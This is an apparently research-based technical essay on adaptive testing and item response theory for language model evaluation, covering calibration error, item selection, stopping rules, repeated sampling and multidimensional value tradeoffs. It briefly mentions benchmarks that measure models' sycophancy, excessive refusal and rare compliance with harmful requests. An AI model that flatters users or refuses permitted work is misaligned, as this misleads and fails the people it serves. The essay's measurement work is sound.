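An adaptive test selects items that appear informative, either because they discriminate well or because calibration overestimated their discrimination. Suppose a bank has 300 items located at the model's trait level, all with a true discrimination (a) of 1, and calibration adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 20 items with the highest estimates will have an average estimated a of about 1.58. A test made of these items would appear to gather 2.5 times as much information as it did, and its reported standard error would be about 37 percent too small. Twenty items chosen at random would not be biased towards overestimates.

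Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012) measured this effect in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, using simulated exams calibrated on 500 to 2,000 people. Adaptive tests overstated their precision by as much as 40 percent over broad ranges of θ, and the problem grew with the ratio of bank size to test length. They also describe earlier simulations by Wim van der Linden and Cees Glas, which mixed items calibrated on small and large samples. The test used the small-sample items, whose properties were least certain, more often.

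Language model tests are especially prone to this problem because their banks are large and their tests are short. In Olea and colleagues' simulations, the bank held at most about 39 items for each one asked. Choosing ten items from OR-Bench-Hard, the benchmark of harmless requests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, raises that ratio to about 130, with far fewer respondents for calibration. The selected items may still be better than random ones, but the standard error will probably be too small.

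Calibration error can also bias the estimate of θ. Fink, König and Frey simulated a bank of 300 items calibrated on 100, 300 or 500 respondents in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* (2025). With the usual procedure, the bias in θ reached 40 percent of a standard deviation in the worst cases, mainly at the extremes of the scale. This is worrying for safety tests because they should catch unusually compliant models, which would fall near an extreme.

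Their best remedy accounts for uncertainty in each item's a and b. Calibration produces 10,000 plausible pairs of values for every item instead of one, and the test averages over them when it chooses an item and updates θ. This cut the worst bias by 84 percent, and with 300 or more respondents the estimates were almost unbiased. These tests also used a different calibration method, which pulls extreme item estimates towards the average, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from averaging during the test. A tester with 100 models has good reason to use both the averaging and this calibration method.

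### Calibrating on thousands of models

A more direct solution is to find more models. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) present ATLAS, an adaptive test calibrated on published answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. They had between 3,467 and 4,680 models for calibration, depending on the benchmark, and set aside about a tenth as many for testing. Four of the five benchmarks test reasoning or knowledge. The fifth, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and comes closest to measuring a disposition.

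ATLAS filters items before calibrating them. It drops items that more than 95 percent of models get right, items whose results hardly vary between models, and items whose results have a correlation below 0.1 with the models' total scores. The correlation filter makes sense for an exam, where such an item is often ambiguous or wrongly marked. In a values test, it could remove valid items. If 90 items pit honesty against kindness and ten pit honesty against loyalty, the ten might correlate weakly with the total because they measure something different. Removing them would make the models' values look more coherent than they are.

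Land and Bikel use calibration data to look for wrong answer keys. For each item, they compare a curve that rises with ability to one that falls, and flag the item if the falling curve fits better, since stronger models are then less likely to give the official answer. A language model that reviewed several strong models' opinions judged 95 percent of the 200 most strongly flagged items to be mislabelled. A values test could use the same comparison to find items scored in the wrong direction. A falling curve there would show only that an item is inconsistent with the others, and a person would still have to decide whether the item or the others were wrong.

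Fitting thousands of items at once takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues divided each bank into 6 to 50 subsets of at least 100 items and calibrated each subset separately. Each subset then had its own scale, but the same models had answered all of them, so the researchers could align the scales by matching the models' mean and standard deviation. Suppose the models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 on one subset, and 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8 on another. An item from the second subset with b = 1.4 and a = 1.6 then has b = (1.4 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.5 and a = 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 on the first subset's scale.

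Matching the average scores of two subsets of items would be convenient for a values test that adds items over time. But the averages of any two sets of scores can be matched, even if one set measures honesty and the other thrift, so matching them does not show that the subsets measure the same trait. A tester should first check that the models rank in a similar order on both.

Li and colleagues also checked how well their response model fits, which earlier item banks for language models had not reported. They used RMSEA, a measure of the gap between predicted and observed answers to items and pairs of items. By convention, a value below 0.05 is good and one above 0.10 is poor. ATLAS scored between 0.044 and 0.069. MetaBench, an earlier bank, did about as well on three benchmarks but scored 0.139 on TruthfulQA. For tinyBenchmarks, another earlier bank, Li and colleagues report values from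 364 to 647, which they attribute to an attempt to estimate up to 15 traits from 395 models. Values so far outside the usual range suggest that the calculation failed, so they probably should not count as a measurement of fit.

ATLAS also fitted worst on TruthfulQA, which had the largest share of item pairs (2.1 percent) whose answers remained noticeably correlated after accounting for θ. One benchmark is weak evidence, but a single scale may describe a disposition less well than it describes arithmetic skill.

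Two further experiments used science questions from the ARC benchmark to test whether the calibration carries over to unfamiliar models. In the first, Li and colleagues calibrated the items without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then tested that family. In the second, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At the strictest precision setting, the average error in θ was 0.084 for a random split of models, 0.091 for Mixtral and 0.126 for the later models.

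These figures are encouraging, but they compare the short adaptive test with a θ from the full bank that relies on the same item properties. If an item's location were wrong for Mixtral, the error would affect both estimates, and the comparison could miss much of it. A better check is how accurately the test predicts the percentage of questions a model gets right, because this percentage doesn't depend on calibration. The average error in that prediction rose from 3.2 percentage points for the random split to 4.4 for both Mixtral and the later models, which is still fairly small. However, these were science questions, and locations for refusals or value tradeoffs might not carry over as well, since a developer can deliberately change a model's refusal policy from one release to the next.

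### More information from each model

No public archive on this scale seems to exist for value tradeoffs. But a language model, unlike a person, can answer the same item many times without remembering earlier attempts, so the tester can record the probability of the keyed answer instead of a single yes or no.

In principle, using a model's exact answer probabilities instead of its yes/no answers greatly reduces the number of models needed. In the 2PL, the log-odds of the keyed answer are a straight line in θ, a(θ − b), so if the θs are known, probabilities from two models are enough to find a and b. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this in simulations where the θs were also unknown. When all items had the same a, probabilities from two simulated models gave nearly perfect item estimates, while yes/no answers required at least 64 models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters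 for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that probabilities gave the smallest errors for any given number of models. With either kind of answer, errors shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving them still took four times as many.

The result for two models depends on favourable assumptions. The simulation measured each probability with a standard error of 0.01. For a model that refuses half the time, this would take about 2,500 answers to one item, unless the tester can read the probabilities directly. The simulated models also followed the response curves exactly, whereas real models have quirks. Some tend to turn down round sums of money, for example. Repeated answers reduce the randomness within each model but don't average out its quirks, so they cannot replace a varied sample of models.

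Scoring also adds noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8 percent of items for a benchmark scored by a classifier, and 25 percent for TruthfulQA, which is scored by similarity to reference answers. This noise flattens an item's curve, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the scenario is poor when only the scoring rule needs replacing.

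### Reading an item's location from a rubric

Researchers can also calibrate items without testing any models. They can use a language model with a written rubric to estimate how strong a disposition would have to be to change the answer to an item. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this for the four scales in their steering experiment, and Romero and colleagues extended it to 28 propensities in October 2026.

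Experts wrote a rubric for each propensity, with examples for each of seven levels from −3 to +3. On the risk scale, the examples for the three negative levels offer a choice between a certain $100 and a gamble. Preferring a 50 percent chance of $160, worth $80 on average, takes only a mild taste for risk and marks level −1. Preferring a 10 percent chance of $500, worth $50 on average, marks level −2, and preferring a 1 percent chance of $1,000, worth $10, marks level −3. GPT-4o then wrote items intended for particular levels. GPT-5.1 read each item alongside the rubric, without seeing the intended levels, and judged the range of levels at which a model should still choose well.

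The two intervals were identical for 30.5 percent of the items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2 percent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who ignored the items and always answered "−2 to +2" would reach 67 percent. The battery uses six intended intervals in equal numbers, and that answer is within one level of four of them.

| Intended interval | Identical (%) | Within one level (%) | Would "−2 to +2" be within one level? |
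|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 0 | 8.8 | 71.8 | No |
| −3 to +1 | 33.4 | 89.8 | Yes |
| −3 to +2 | 52.5 | 96.5 | Yes |
| −2 to +3 | 59.7 | 96.0 | Yes |
| −1 to +3 | 21.0 | 82.7 | Yes |
| 0 to +3 | 7.7 | 62.5 | No |

GPT-5.1 clearly did better than this lazy rater on the two intervals that end or begin at zero, so its judgements contain some information. But it was rarely exact there, and these items are meant to detect the mildest biases. Its ratings were particularly inaccurate for two of the ten human values in the battery. They were within one level for only 54.4 percent of the items for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and 64.4 percent of those for benevolence, both below the lazy rater's score. For cooperativeness, the figure was 97.1 percent.

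Even perfect agreement would have shown only that two language models apply the same rubric the same way. Romero and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for the intervals and that the comparison does not estimate any system's θ. So the battery does not yet show that a model that fails the −2 items on risk behaves more recklessly than one that fails only the −1 items. The earlier steering experiment is some evidence that rubric locations can work, but only for four propensities.

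A rubric has a clear advantage over a sample of models, because level −2 on the risk scale means the same thing regardless of which other models exist. But a rubric doesn't provide an estimate of an item's discrimination, a. If the tester gives all items the same discrimination, selection won't favor items whose discrimination was overestimated, but it also can't avoid vague items. A sensible compromise might be to use the rubric's location for each item as a prior for b and update it with models' answers, which would require fewer models than estimating b from answers alone.

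### Related models and differential item functioning

Counting models exaggerates how much evidence a calibration has. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* used 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but only 869 were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Its analysis treats this redundancy as harmless for item estimates, which may be too optimistic. The response model accounts for related models having a similar θ, but not for quirks they share on a particular item, perhaps because they learned from the same examples of refusals.

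A standard correction for grouped observations, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to related prompts, gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the average group size, and ρ is the correlation within groups. For calibration, ρ should be the correlation that remains after accounting for θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models come from 36 developers, so m is 5.3. If ρ were 0.3, which is only a guess, the 192 models would give as much information as about 83 independent ones. The number could be lower, because the groups vary greatly in size and some developers build on others' models. Nous Research's Hermes 3 models, for example, are versions of Meta's Llama.

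Models from separate developers aren't necessarily independent either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge the relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Land and Bikel addressed this problem by choosing 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Such a sample is smaller, but its size better reflects how much evidence it contains.

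Model families can also differ in a way that a larger sample does not correct. An item shows differential item functioning if models with the same θ but from different groups have different probabilities of giving the keyed answer. Testing agencies check for this between candidates of different backgrounds, and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checks for it between language versions of the same benchmark. For values tests, the most important groups are probably model families, since each developer trains its models on its own policies.

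If one developer trains its models to be especially wary of medical paperwork, the fake doctor's note might have b = −1 for that developer's models and b = 1 for everyone else's, with a = 2 in both groups. Calibrating on equal numbers of models from each group would produce a single curve with b near 0 and a near 1, which describes neither group. That curve understates how well the item discriminates within each group and makes the wary developer's models seem stricter in general than they are. One such item hardly matters on a fixed test of 500 items, but it could noticeably shift the estimate on an adaptive test of ten.

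Land and Bikel found a pattern of this kind among reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers. They held the items' properties fixed and estimated θ separately for each type of item. The models' θ estimates were above their own averages on items about people's preferences between answers, and below them on factual and mathematical questions. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 of the standard deviation across models.

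Checking every item for such differences takes many models from each family, and few families are large enough. Most of Özdemir's calibrations failed with 40 respondents, and even the Alibaba family has only 36 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' sample. A tester can ease the problem by first estimating each model's θ from the other items and then comparing families on one item at a time, which leaves far fewer unknowns. This works only if most of the other items work the same way in every family. If a developer's policy affects all the items in a medical test, its effect will look like a difference in θ.

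Items can also change over time, a form of differential functioning between older and newer models. If developers start training models to answer drug questions that they used to refuse, the old locations for those items will be wrong for new models. Testers then need to recalibrate. They can link the new scale to the old one through items that seem not to have changed or, if the old models are still available, by giving them the new items.

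New items can join a bank without a full recalibration. In online calibration, which exam boards have used in various forms for decades, the tester includes new items in ordinary tests and fits each one using the θs estimated from the established items. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) warns that treating those θs as exact biases the new items' discriminations towards zero. A small initial calibration has the opposite error, so a growing bank could have inflated discriminations for its old items and understated ones for its new items. The test would then keep choosing the old items even if the new ones were better.

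## Choosing the next item and deciding when to stop

Once a bank has estimates of a and b for its items, the tester needs a rule for choosing each item and a rule for ending the test. Both usually rest on Fisher information. The slope of the 2PL curve is aP(1 − P), so an item's information works out as

I(θ) = a² · P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of the keyed answer at θ. The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which happens when the item's location equals the model's θ. An item with a = 1.5 then has an information of 0.56. This falls to 0.36 if the model gives the keyed answer 80 percent of the time, and to 0.11 at 95 percent. One item that the model could answer either way is therefore worth about five that it nearly always answers the same way. If the tester already knows that a model will refuse a request, watching it refuse adds very little.

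An item can have even odds and still provide little information. When a = 0.2, for example, both answers are equally likely at the item's location, but the information there is only 0.01 because the answer hardly depends on θ.

### A single tradeoff, worked by hand

Suppose a tester wants to know the price at which a model will accept an hour's wait on its user's behalf. Declining is the keyed answer. On the scale, 0 stands for €8 and each unit doubles the payment, so offers from −3 to 3 run from €1 to €64. Every offer has a = 1.5, so a model declines an offer of half its price about 82 percent of the time. Before the test, the tester assumes that θ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

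After each answer, the tester multiplies this prior by the probability of all the answers so far, for every possible θ. The result is the posterior distribution. Its mean and its peak, the mode, are both common estimates of θ. The mode is easier to find by hand. With this prior, it is the θ that satisfies

θ = a · Σ (xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ))

where xⱼ is 1 if the model declined offer j and 0 if it accepted. Each term on the right measures how far an answer departed from what θ predicts. The standard error is approximately 1 / √(1 + ΣIⱼ(θ)), in which the 1 is the information in the prior.

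The first offer is €8, at b = 0, and the model declines. The equation becomes θ = 1.5 × (1 − P(θ)), and trial and error gives θ = 0.49. The item's information at this estimate is also 0.49, so the standard error is 1 / √1.49, or 0.82. The next offer matches the new estimate, which is €11.24.

| Offer | Location b | Answer | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €8.00 | 0.00 | Declines | 0.49 | 0.82 |
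| €11.24 | 0.49 | Declines | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| €14.62 | 0.87 | Accepts | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| €11.88 | 0.57 | Declines | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| €14.03 | 0.81 | Accepts | 0.61 | 0.52 |

After five answers, the model's estimated price is about €12.20, but this is still quite imprecise, since one standard error either way covers €8.50 to €17.50. A standard error of 0.3, or about 23 percent of the price, requires a total information of 1 / 0.3², or 11.1. Ignoring the prior, 20 perfectly placed offers would provide this much. Offers drawn at random between €1 and €64 provide only 0.24 each on average for a model near the middle of the range, so the tester would need about 45 of them. The number rises to 54 for a model at θ = 2 and to 89 for one at θ = 3, because half the possible offers are then far too low to be useful.

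No real test places every offer perfectly, since the early estimates are wrong. But the five offers in the table still provide 95 percent of the information they would have provided if all of them had been placed at the final estimate.

### Bisection and staircases

When an item includes a payment, the tester can also search for the price by bisection, which halves the remaining range after each answer and needs no response model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies this to 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. The researchers fixed the immediate sum and the delay, then varied the later sum in up to 20 steps to find where the model switched. For example, a model that is indifferent between $50 now and $80 in 30 days has a discount rate of (80/50 − 1) / 30, or 2 percent a day. If a model still preferred the immediate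 sum to one 20 times larger, the researchers recorded the boundary as not found.

Twenty halvings narrow a range of $1,000 to about a tenth of a cent, which is surely more precise than the model's preferences. The precision is real only if the model always refuses offers below its price and accepts offers above it. A model whose price is about €12, and whose choices are as noisy as a = 1.5 implies, will accept €8 about 29 percent of the time. If it does so on the first offer, bisection permanently discards everything above €8. The posterior distribution never rules out a region entirely, so later answers can correct the mistake.

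However, the answers in the table are all consistent with a clean switch between €11.88 and €14.03. A tester who knew that the model switched cleanly would already know its price to within about 9 percent. The standard error of 0.52 comes mostly from assuming that a = 1.5. The tester sets b by choosing the payment but still has to estimate a from data, and a wrong estimate leads to either unnecessary questions or overconfidence in the result.

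*Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes a compromise called a staircase, which perception researchers often use. To apply it to a tradeoff, the tester would raise the offer by one step after each refusal and lower it by one step after each acceptance. The offers then hover around the indifference point, and a stray answer adds only a few questions. If the tester instead raises the offer by three steps after a refusal and lowers it by one after an acceptance, the offers hover around the payment that the model accepts 75 percent of the time. On a 2PL curve, these two points are ln 3 / a apart, so running both staircases also gives an estimate of a.

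### Choosing items when the estimate is still poor

Most adaptive tests choose the item with the highest Fisher information at the current estimate. This is fast and works well once the estimate is roughly right. Zhuang and colleagues note that it works less well early in a test, when the estimate may be far from the true θ. One remedy they describe is to score each item by how well it distinguishes the current estimate from other values within 3/√t of it, where t is the number of answers so far. This range shrinks from 3 units either side of the estimate after one answer to about 0.95 after ten.

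A more general approach is Bayesian experimental design, a theory of how to choose experiments by what they should teach. It scores an item by its expected information gain, which for a yes/no answer is

EIG = h(average P) − average h(P)

Here h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an answer with probability p. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. Both averages are over the whole posterior distribution of θ. The first term is how uncertain the answer is now, and the second is how uncertain it would still be if the tester knew θ.

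*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with the game Twenty Questions. If the player knows that the mystery person is male and was born in the twentieth century, asking whether he is European has an expected gain of 0.80 bits, because the answer is uncertain now but would be fairly clear if the player knew who he was. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, but asking has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits, because the player could not predict the answer even after learning who he was. A dilemma so vague that models pick an option at random has a low expected gain for the same reason.

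The two rules can disagree sharply at the start of a test. Suppose θ has the same prior as in the worked example and the bank has two unused items, the first with a = 1.5 and b = 0 and the second with a = 10 and b = 0.8. At the current estimate of 0, their Fisher information is 0.56 and 0.03, so the usual rule picks the first item. But their expected information gain is 0.24 and 0.62 bits. The second item is the better choice because the response to it almost settles whether θ is above 0.8, and there is about a one in five chance that it is.

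Expected information gain also avoids the earlier problem with two-sided items. If a model is equally likely to be at −1.9 or 1.9, an interval item from −1.9 to 1.9 has an expected gain of zero, because success is equally likely at both points. A one-sided item with a = 1 and b = 0 has an expected gain of 0.44 bits, so the rule picks it.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) object in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* that such methods need a lot of computation and choose each question without planning for the ones after it. Most of the computation goes into using a language model to generate and check hypotheses in words. With a single numerical θ, the calculation takes a fraction of a second. Items are still chosen one at a time without planning ahead, but that probably matters little when the test measures one trait with yes/no items.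 A sensible test could use expected information gain for the first ten items or so and Fisher information after that, when the two rules usually agree.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration of item selection on language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They calibrated six benchmarks with the 2PL, using 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points each during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, estimates θ by the posterior mode and always picks the unused item with the highest Fisher information. As a model improved during training, the method moved from very easy items to harder ones.

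To separate the effect of selection from the effect of scoring, they compared it with two simpler methods that draw items at random. One scores models by the percentage correct, and the other by an IRT estimate of θ. The measure below is how far a model's predicted rank was from its actual rank on a different benchmark of the same ability, so lower is better.

| Number of items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, IRT estimate | Fluid Benchmarking |
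|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With ten items, IRT scoring accounts for 5.9 places of the improvement and adaptive selection for the other 4.0. With 500 items, adaptive selection adds almost nothing to the accuracy of the ranking, but it still makes the results much steadier. Fluid Benchmarking scored 4.9 with 500 items on a measure of how much a model's score varies between neighbouring points in training, compared with 10.2 and 10.9 for the two random methods.

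Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled questions than random selection did, averaging 0.01 rather than 0.75 per 100-item test from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. This is probably because mislabelled questions have low discrimination. In a values test, avoiding low-discrimination items could exclude valid ones, as ATLAS's correlation filter could.

The bank also cannot rank models beyond the range of those used to calibrate it. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items no calibration model answered correctly all get about the same difficulty, so the test cannot measure how far above that level a new model is. The same would happen to requests that every calibration model refused. Because the selection rule is deterministic, two models that answer alike get the same items. Secure exams add some randomness to prevent this.

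### Fixed length or target precision

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of items. It makes costs predictable, but it gives some models more items than necessary and others too few. The usual alternative is to stop when the standard error reaches a target. *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Schizotypal Personality Disorder* uses targets of 0.447, 0.386 and 0.316, with a maximum of 50 items. If θ has a standard deviation of 1 among the people tested, reliability is 1 minus the square of the standard error, so these targets correspond to reliabilities of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The target of 0.3 in the worked example corresponds to 0.91.

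Hofmann and colleagues wanted to distinguish between models, so they stopped testing when the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. On one benchmark, this rule required about 20 items for a model early in its training and more than 80 for the same model midway through. A fixed 50-item test would have been longer than necessary at the early stage and too short at the later one.

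If calibration has exaggerated the items' discriminations, such a rule stops the test too soon. Setting a minimum length is a cheap precaution.

A tester without a calibrated item bank can still stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) presents a Bayesian method that estimates a model's success rate on a benchmark and stops when the credible interval for that rate is narrow enough. By default, the interval has a 97 percent probability of containing the rate. The method uses one threshold for when to stop repeating an item and another for when to stop the whole task.

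Pilditch tried it in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item, using a target width of 5 percentage points. It would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the attempts. The final scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. Savings were smaller for yes/no scores (59 to 84 percent) than for scores on a continuous scale, because each yes/no answer contains less information.

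These results show that the shorter runs agree with the longer ones, but not that the intervals are accurate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. A tester who needs a firm guarantee should therefore set a stricter target than the default.

When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, the method also treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that the test continues long enough to catch a rare success. It makes no such adjustment near 100 percent. Safety benchmarks usually score a refusal as 1, so a model that complies with a dangerous request once in 200 attempts would have a success rate of 99.5 percent, and the test would not be extended. A tester looking for rare harmful behaviour should score that behaviour as 1 instead.

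The method also cannot be used without changes to decide when to stop an adaptive test. It assumes that items arrive in random order, and Pilditch warns that adaptive selection may violate this assumption. An adaptive test pushes every model's rate towards one half, so its stopping rule should monitor the uncertainty in θ instead.

### Testing against a threshold

A precise estimate of θ is not always necessary. For example, a developer may only want to know whether a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests is above a limit. If the tendency is far from the limit, very few items should be enough to tell.

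The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control. In *Advanced Pass Fail Decisions* (Thompson, 2010), the tester picks one value of θ just below the limit and one just above it. Either verdict is acceptable for a model between the two, because it is so close to the limit. After each answer, the tester divides the probability of all the answers so far at the upper value by their probability at the lower value, and stops when this ratio is very high or very low.

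Suppose the limit is θ = 0, the two values are −0.5 and 0.5, and the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of error on each side. The test then stops when the ratio reaches 19 or 1/19. If every item has b = 0 and a = 1.5, each keyed answer multiplies the ratio by 2.12 and each non-keyed answer divides it by 2.12, so the test ends once there are four more of one kind of answer than the other. On average this takes between four and five items for a model at θ = 2, about ten for one at 0.5, and 16 for one at the limit. Estimating θ to within 0.3 would take about 20 items whatever the model's θ.

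The items in this example are all at the limit rather than at the model's θ, because they only need to show which side of the limit the model is on. Thompson's earlier guide lists both ways of choosing items for such tests. When every item is at the limit, only the length of the test adapts to the model.

The SPRT also works on a plain success rate. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the number of trials needed to detect a drop in an AI agent's success rate from 90 to 80 percent. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 109. The paper reports that the SPRT needs an average of 52 if the rate has not dropped and 34 if it has, but the second figure appears to be a mistake. Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases, about half as many as the fixed test.

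Another option is to stop when a confidence interval for θ lies entirely on one side of the limit. According to *Application of Sequential Interval Estimation to Adaptive Mastery Testing*, a one-sided interval needs on average a quarter as many items as a fixed-width interval for the same risk of misclassification. However, a tester who checks an ordinary 95 percent interval after every answer has many opportunities to stop on a chance result. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses wider intervals that are meant to hold at every sample size at once, but they require many trials. With a 5 percent risk of error, a tester would need about 300 trials without a violation to show that a model breaks a rule less than 10 percent of the time.

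### Asking the same item again

Because a language model doesn't remember earlier attempts, the tester can choose between asking new items and repeating old ones.

Measuring how often a model fails on a particular request requires repeating that request. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models with similar scores after a few answers per prompt could have quite different failure rates when he sampled the same prompts many more times. This is to be expected, because a model that complies with a harmful request 5 percent of the time will refuse three times in a row in 86 percent of tests. Broadwater treats the repeats as independent but warns that they may not be, for example because of how the provider runs the model. If they are not, the error bars are too narrow.

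Repeating an item improves the estimate of θ much less than one might expect, because repeats don't average out a model's quirks on that item. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, asked nine models each item 40 times, in tests that included refusal, excessive refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to give way to the user). They fitted a 1PL response model and compared its predictions with how often the models gave the keyed answer on items near their own level. On these three dispositions, the typical gap was about 0.2. Random variation in 40 answers would alone produce a gap of only about 0.08, and the remaining error, roughly 0.18, comes from the models' quirks on particular items.

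If a tester counted 40 answers to one item with a = 1 as answers to 40 separate items, the standard error of θ would appear to be 0.32. But a departure of 0.18 from the curve shifts θ by about 0.7, so the likely error is closer to 0.8. A test that used the reported standard error to decide when to stop would stop far too early.

The same numbers can guide how to divide 200 questions between new items and repeats. If the model gives the keyed answer half the time overall, asking 200 different items once each estimates that rate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Asking 20 items ten times each gives a standard error of 5.3 points, and asking five items 40 times each gives 8.9. When items are plentiful, the tester should generally ask new ones. A few repeats still help to check whether the model answers an item consistently or varies between answers, and in a tradeoff they also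 help to estimate the parameter a.

Repeating an item also doesn't remove any bias in its wording. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models 40 times each, then did the same with English translations. The probability of a given choice changed by about 0.20 on average, compared with no more than about 0.09 expected from random variation alone, and each model's preferred option flipped in two to six of the dilemmas. Forty repeats in one language would have given precise figures without showing that they depended on the language. Wang and colleagues point out that repeats don't correct a biased judge either, since it will usually make the same mistake each time.

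### Content balancing

A test made of new items can still have narrow coverage, because the most informative items may resemble each other. Suppose an item bank contains dilemmas between honesty and kindness in medicine, work, friendship, school and shopping. If models react most consistently to the medical dilemmas, these will have the highest discriminations, and a rule that only maximises information could fill most of a short test with them. The resulting θ would mainly describe how the model talks to patients, even though it would be labelled as a general measure of how the model weighs honesty against kindness.

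The usual remedy is content balancing. The tester sets each area's share of the test in advance. Before each item, the program finds the area that is furthest below its share and picks the most informative item within it. With 20 items and five equal areas, each area gets four. Large exams have more complicated requirements. The method Stocking and Swanson simulated handles these by penalising departures from the targets instead of forbidding them. Zhuang and colleagues describe newer selection methods that include topic coverage directly in an item's score.

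Balancing reduces precision somewhat, because the best item in the neglected area is often not the best in the bank. If the average information per item in the worked example fell from 0.56 to 0.45, reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take 25 items instead of 20. That is a modest increase for a test that covers everything it is meant to measure. The tester can balance wordings and languages the same way, by treating each as a category with its own share of the items.

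A balanced test can still give a misleading average. A model might give up honesty for a small gain in kindness when the situation involves friends, but hardly ever in medicine. Its overall θ would then fall somewhere between the two and describe its behavior in neither area. The tester can check for this by estimating θ separately in each area, although four items per area will reveal only large differences. If the differences are real, the test needs more than one θ.

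## Measuring several values at once and the tradeoffs between them

A single θ for honesty against kindness cannot distinguish a model that cares a lot about both from one that cares little about either. Multidimensional IRT solves this by giving each trait its own θ, so that a model's position becomes a list of numbers, or vector. With two traits, the 2PL becomes

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where σ is the logistic function, a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations for the two traits, and d does the job of the location. An item with a₂ = 0 measures only the first trait. If both discriminations are positive, the keyed answer expresses both traits, as when a model breaks bad news truthfully and gently. If one is negative, the item sets the traits against each other, as the bad cake question does with candour as the keyed answer.

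### How one item can inform two traits

With two traits, the tester has to track the uncertainty in each θ and how the two uncertainties are related. Suppose that, across models, honesty and kindness each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.65. Before the test, the standard error of each is 1. The tester then asks nine honesty items with a = 1.5, each at even odds, and estimates the model's honesty at 1.

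The standard error for honesty falls to 0.41. The estimate for kindness also rises, from 0 to 0.65, and its standard error falls to 0.80, although none of the items involved kindness. The nine honesty items provide about as much information about kindness as one good kindness item would. If the correlation were 0.9, they would provide as much as nearly four such items.

This saves items but gives inaccurate estimates for unusual models. A model with an honesty of 1 and a kindness of −1 would get the same kindness estimate of 0.65, about two standard errors too high. Testers are often looking for this kind of model, so they should include a few items for every trait, however strong the correlations are.

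Fisher information becomes a matrix. For two traits, its entries are P(1 − P) multiplied by a₁², a₁a₂ and a₂². The psychometrician Daniel Segall proposed in 1996 that an adaptive test of several traits should choose the item that most reduces the determinant of the remaining uncertainty. For two traits, the determinant is V₁V₂ − C², where V₁ and V₂ are the current variances of the two estimates (their squared standard errors) and C is their covariance. If one draws the plausible values of the two traits as an ellipse, its area is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the rule shrinks the ellipse as fast as possible. In practice, it picks the item with the highest value of

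P(1 − P) · (a₁²V₁ + 2a₁a₂C + a₂²V₂)

After the nine honesty items, another honesty item at even odds would score 0.09, while an equally discriminating kindness item would score 0.36. The test therefore moves on to kindness without a separate rule for balancing the traits.

### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

The tester also has to decide how many traits to model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ on each of their eight safety benchmarks for the 134 models with complete scores. They then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations between scores. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent.

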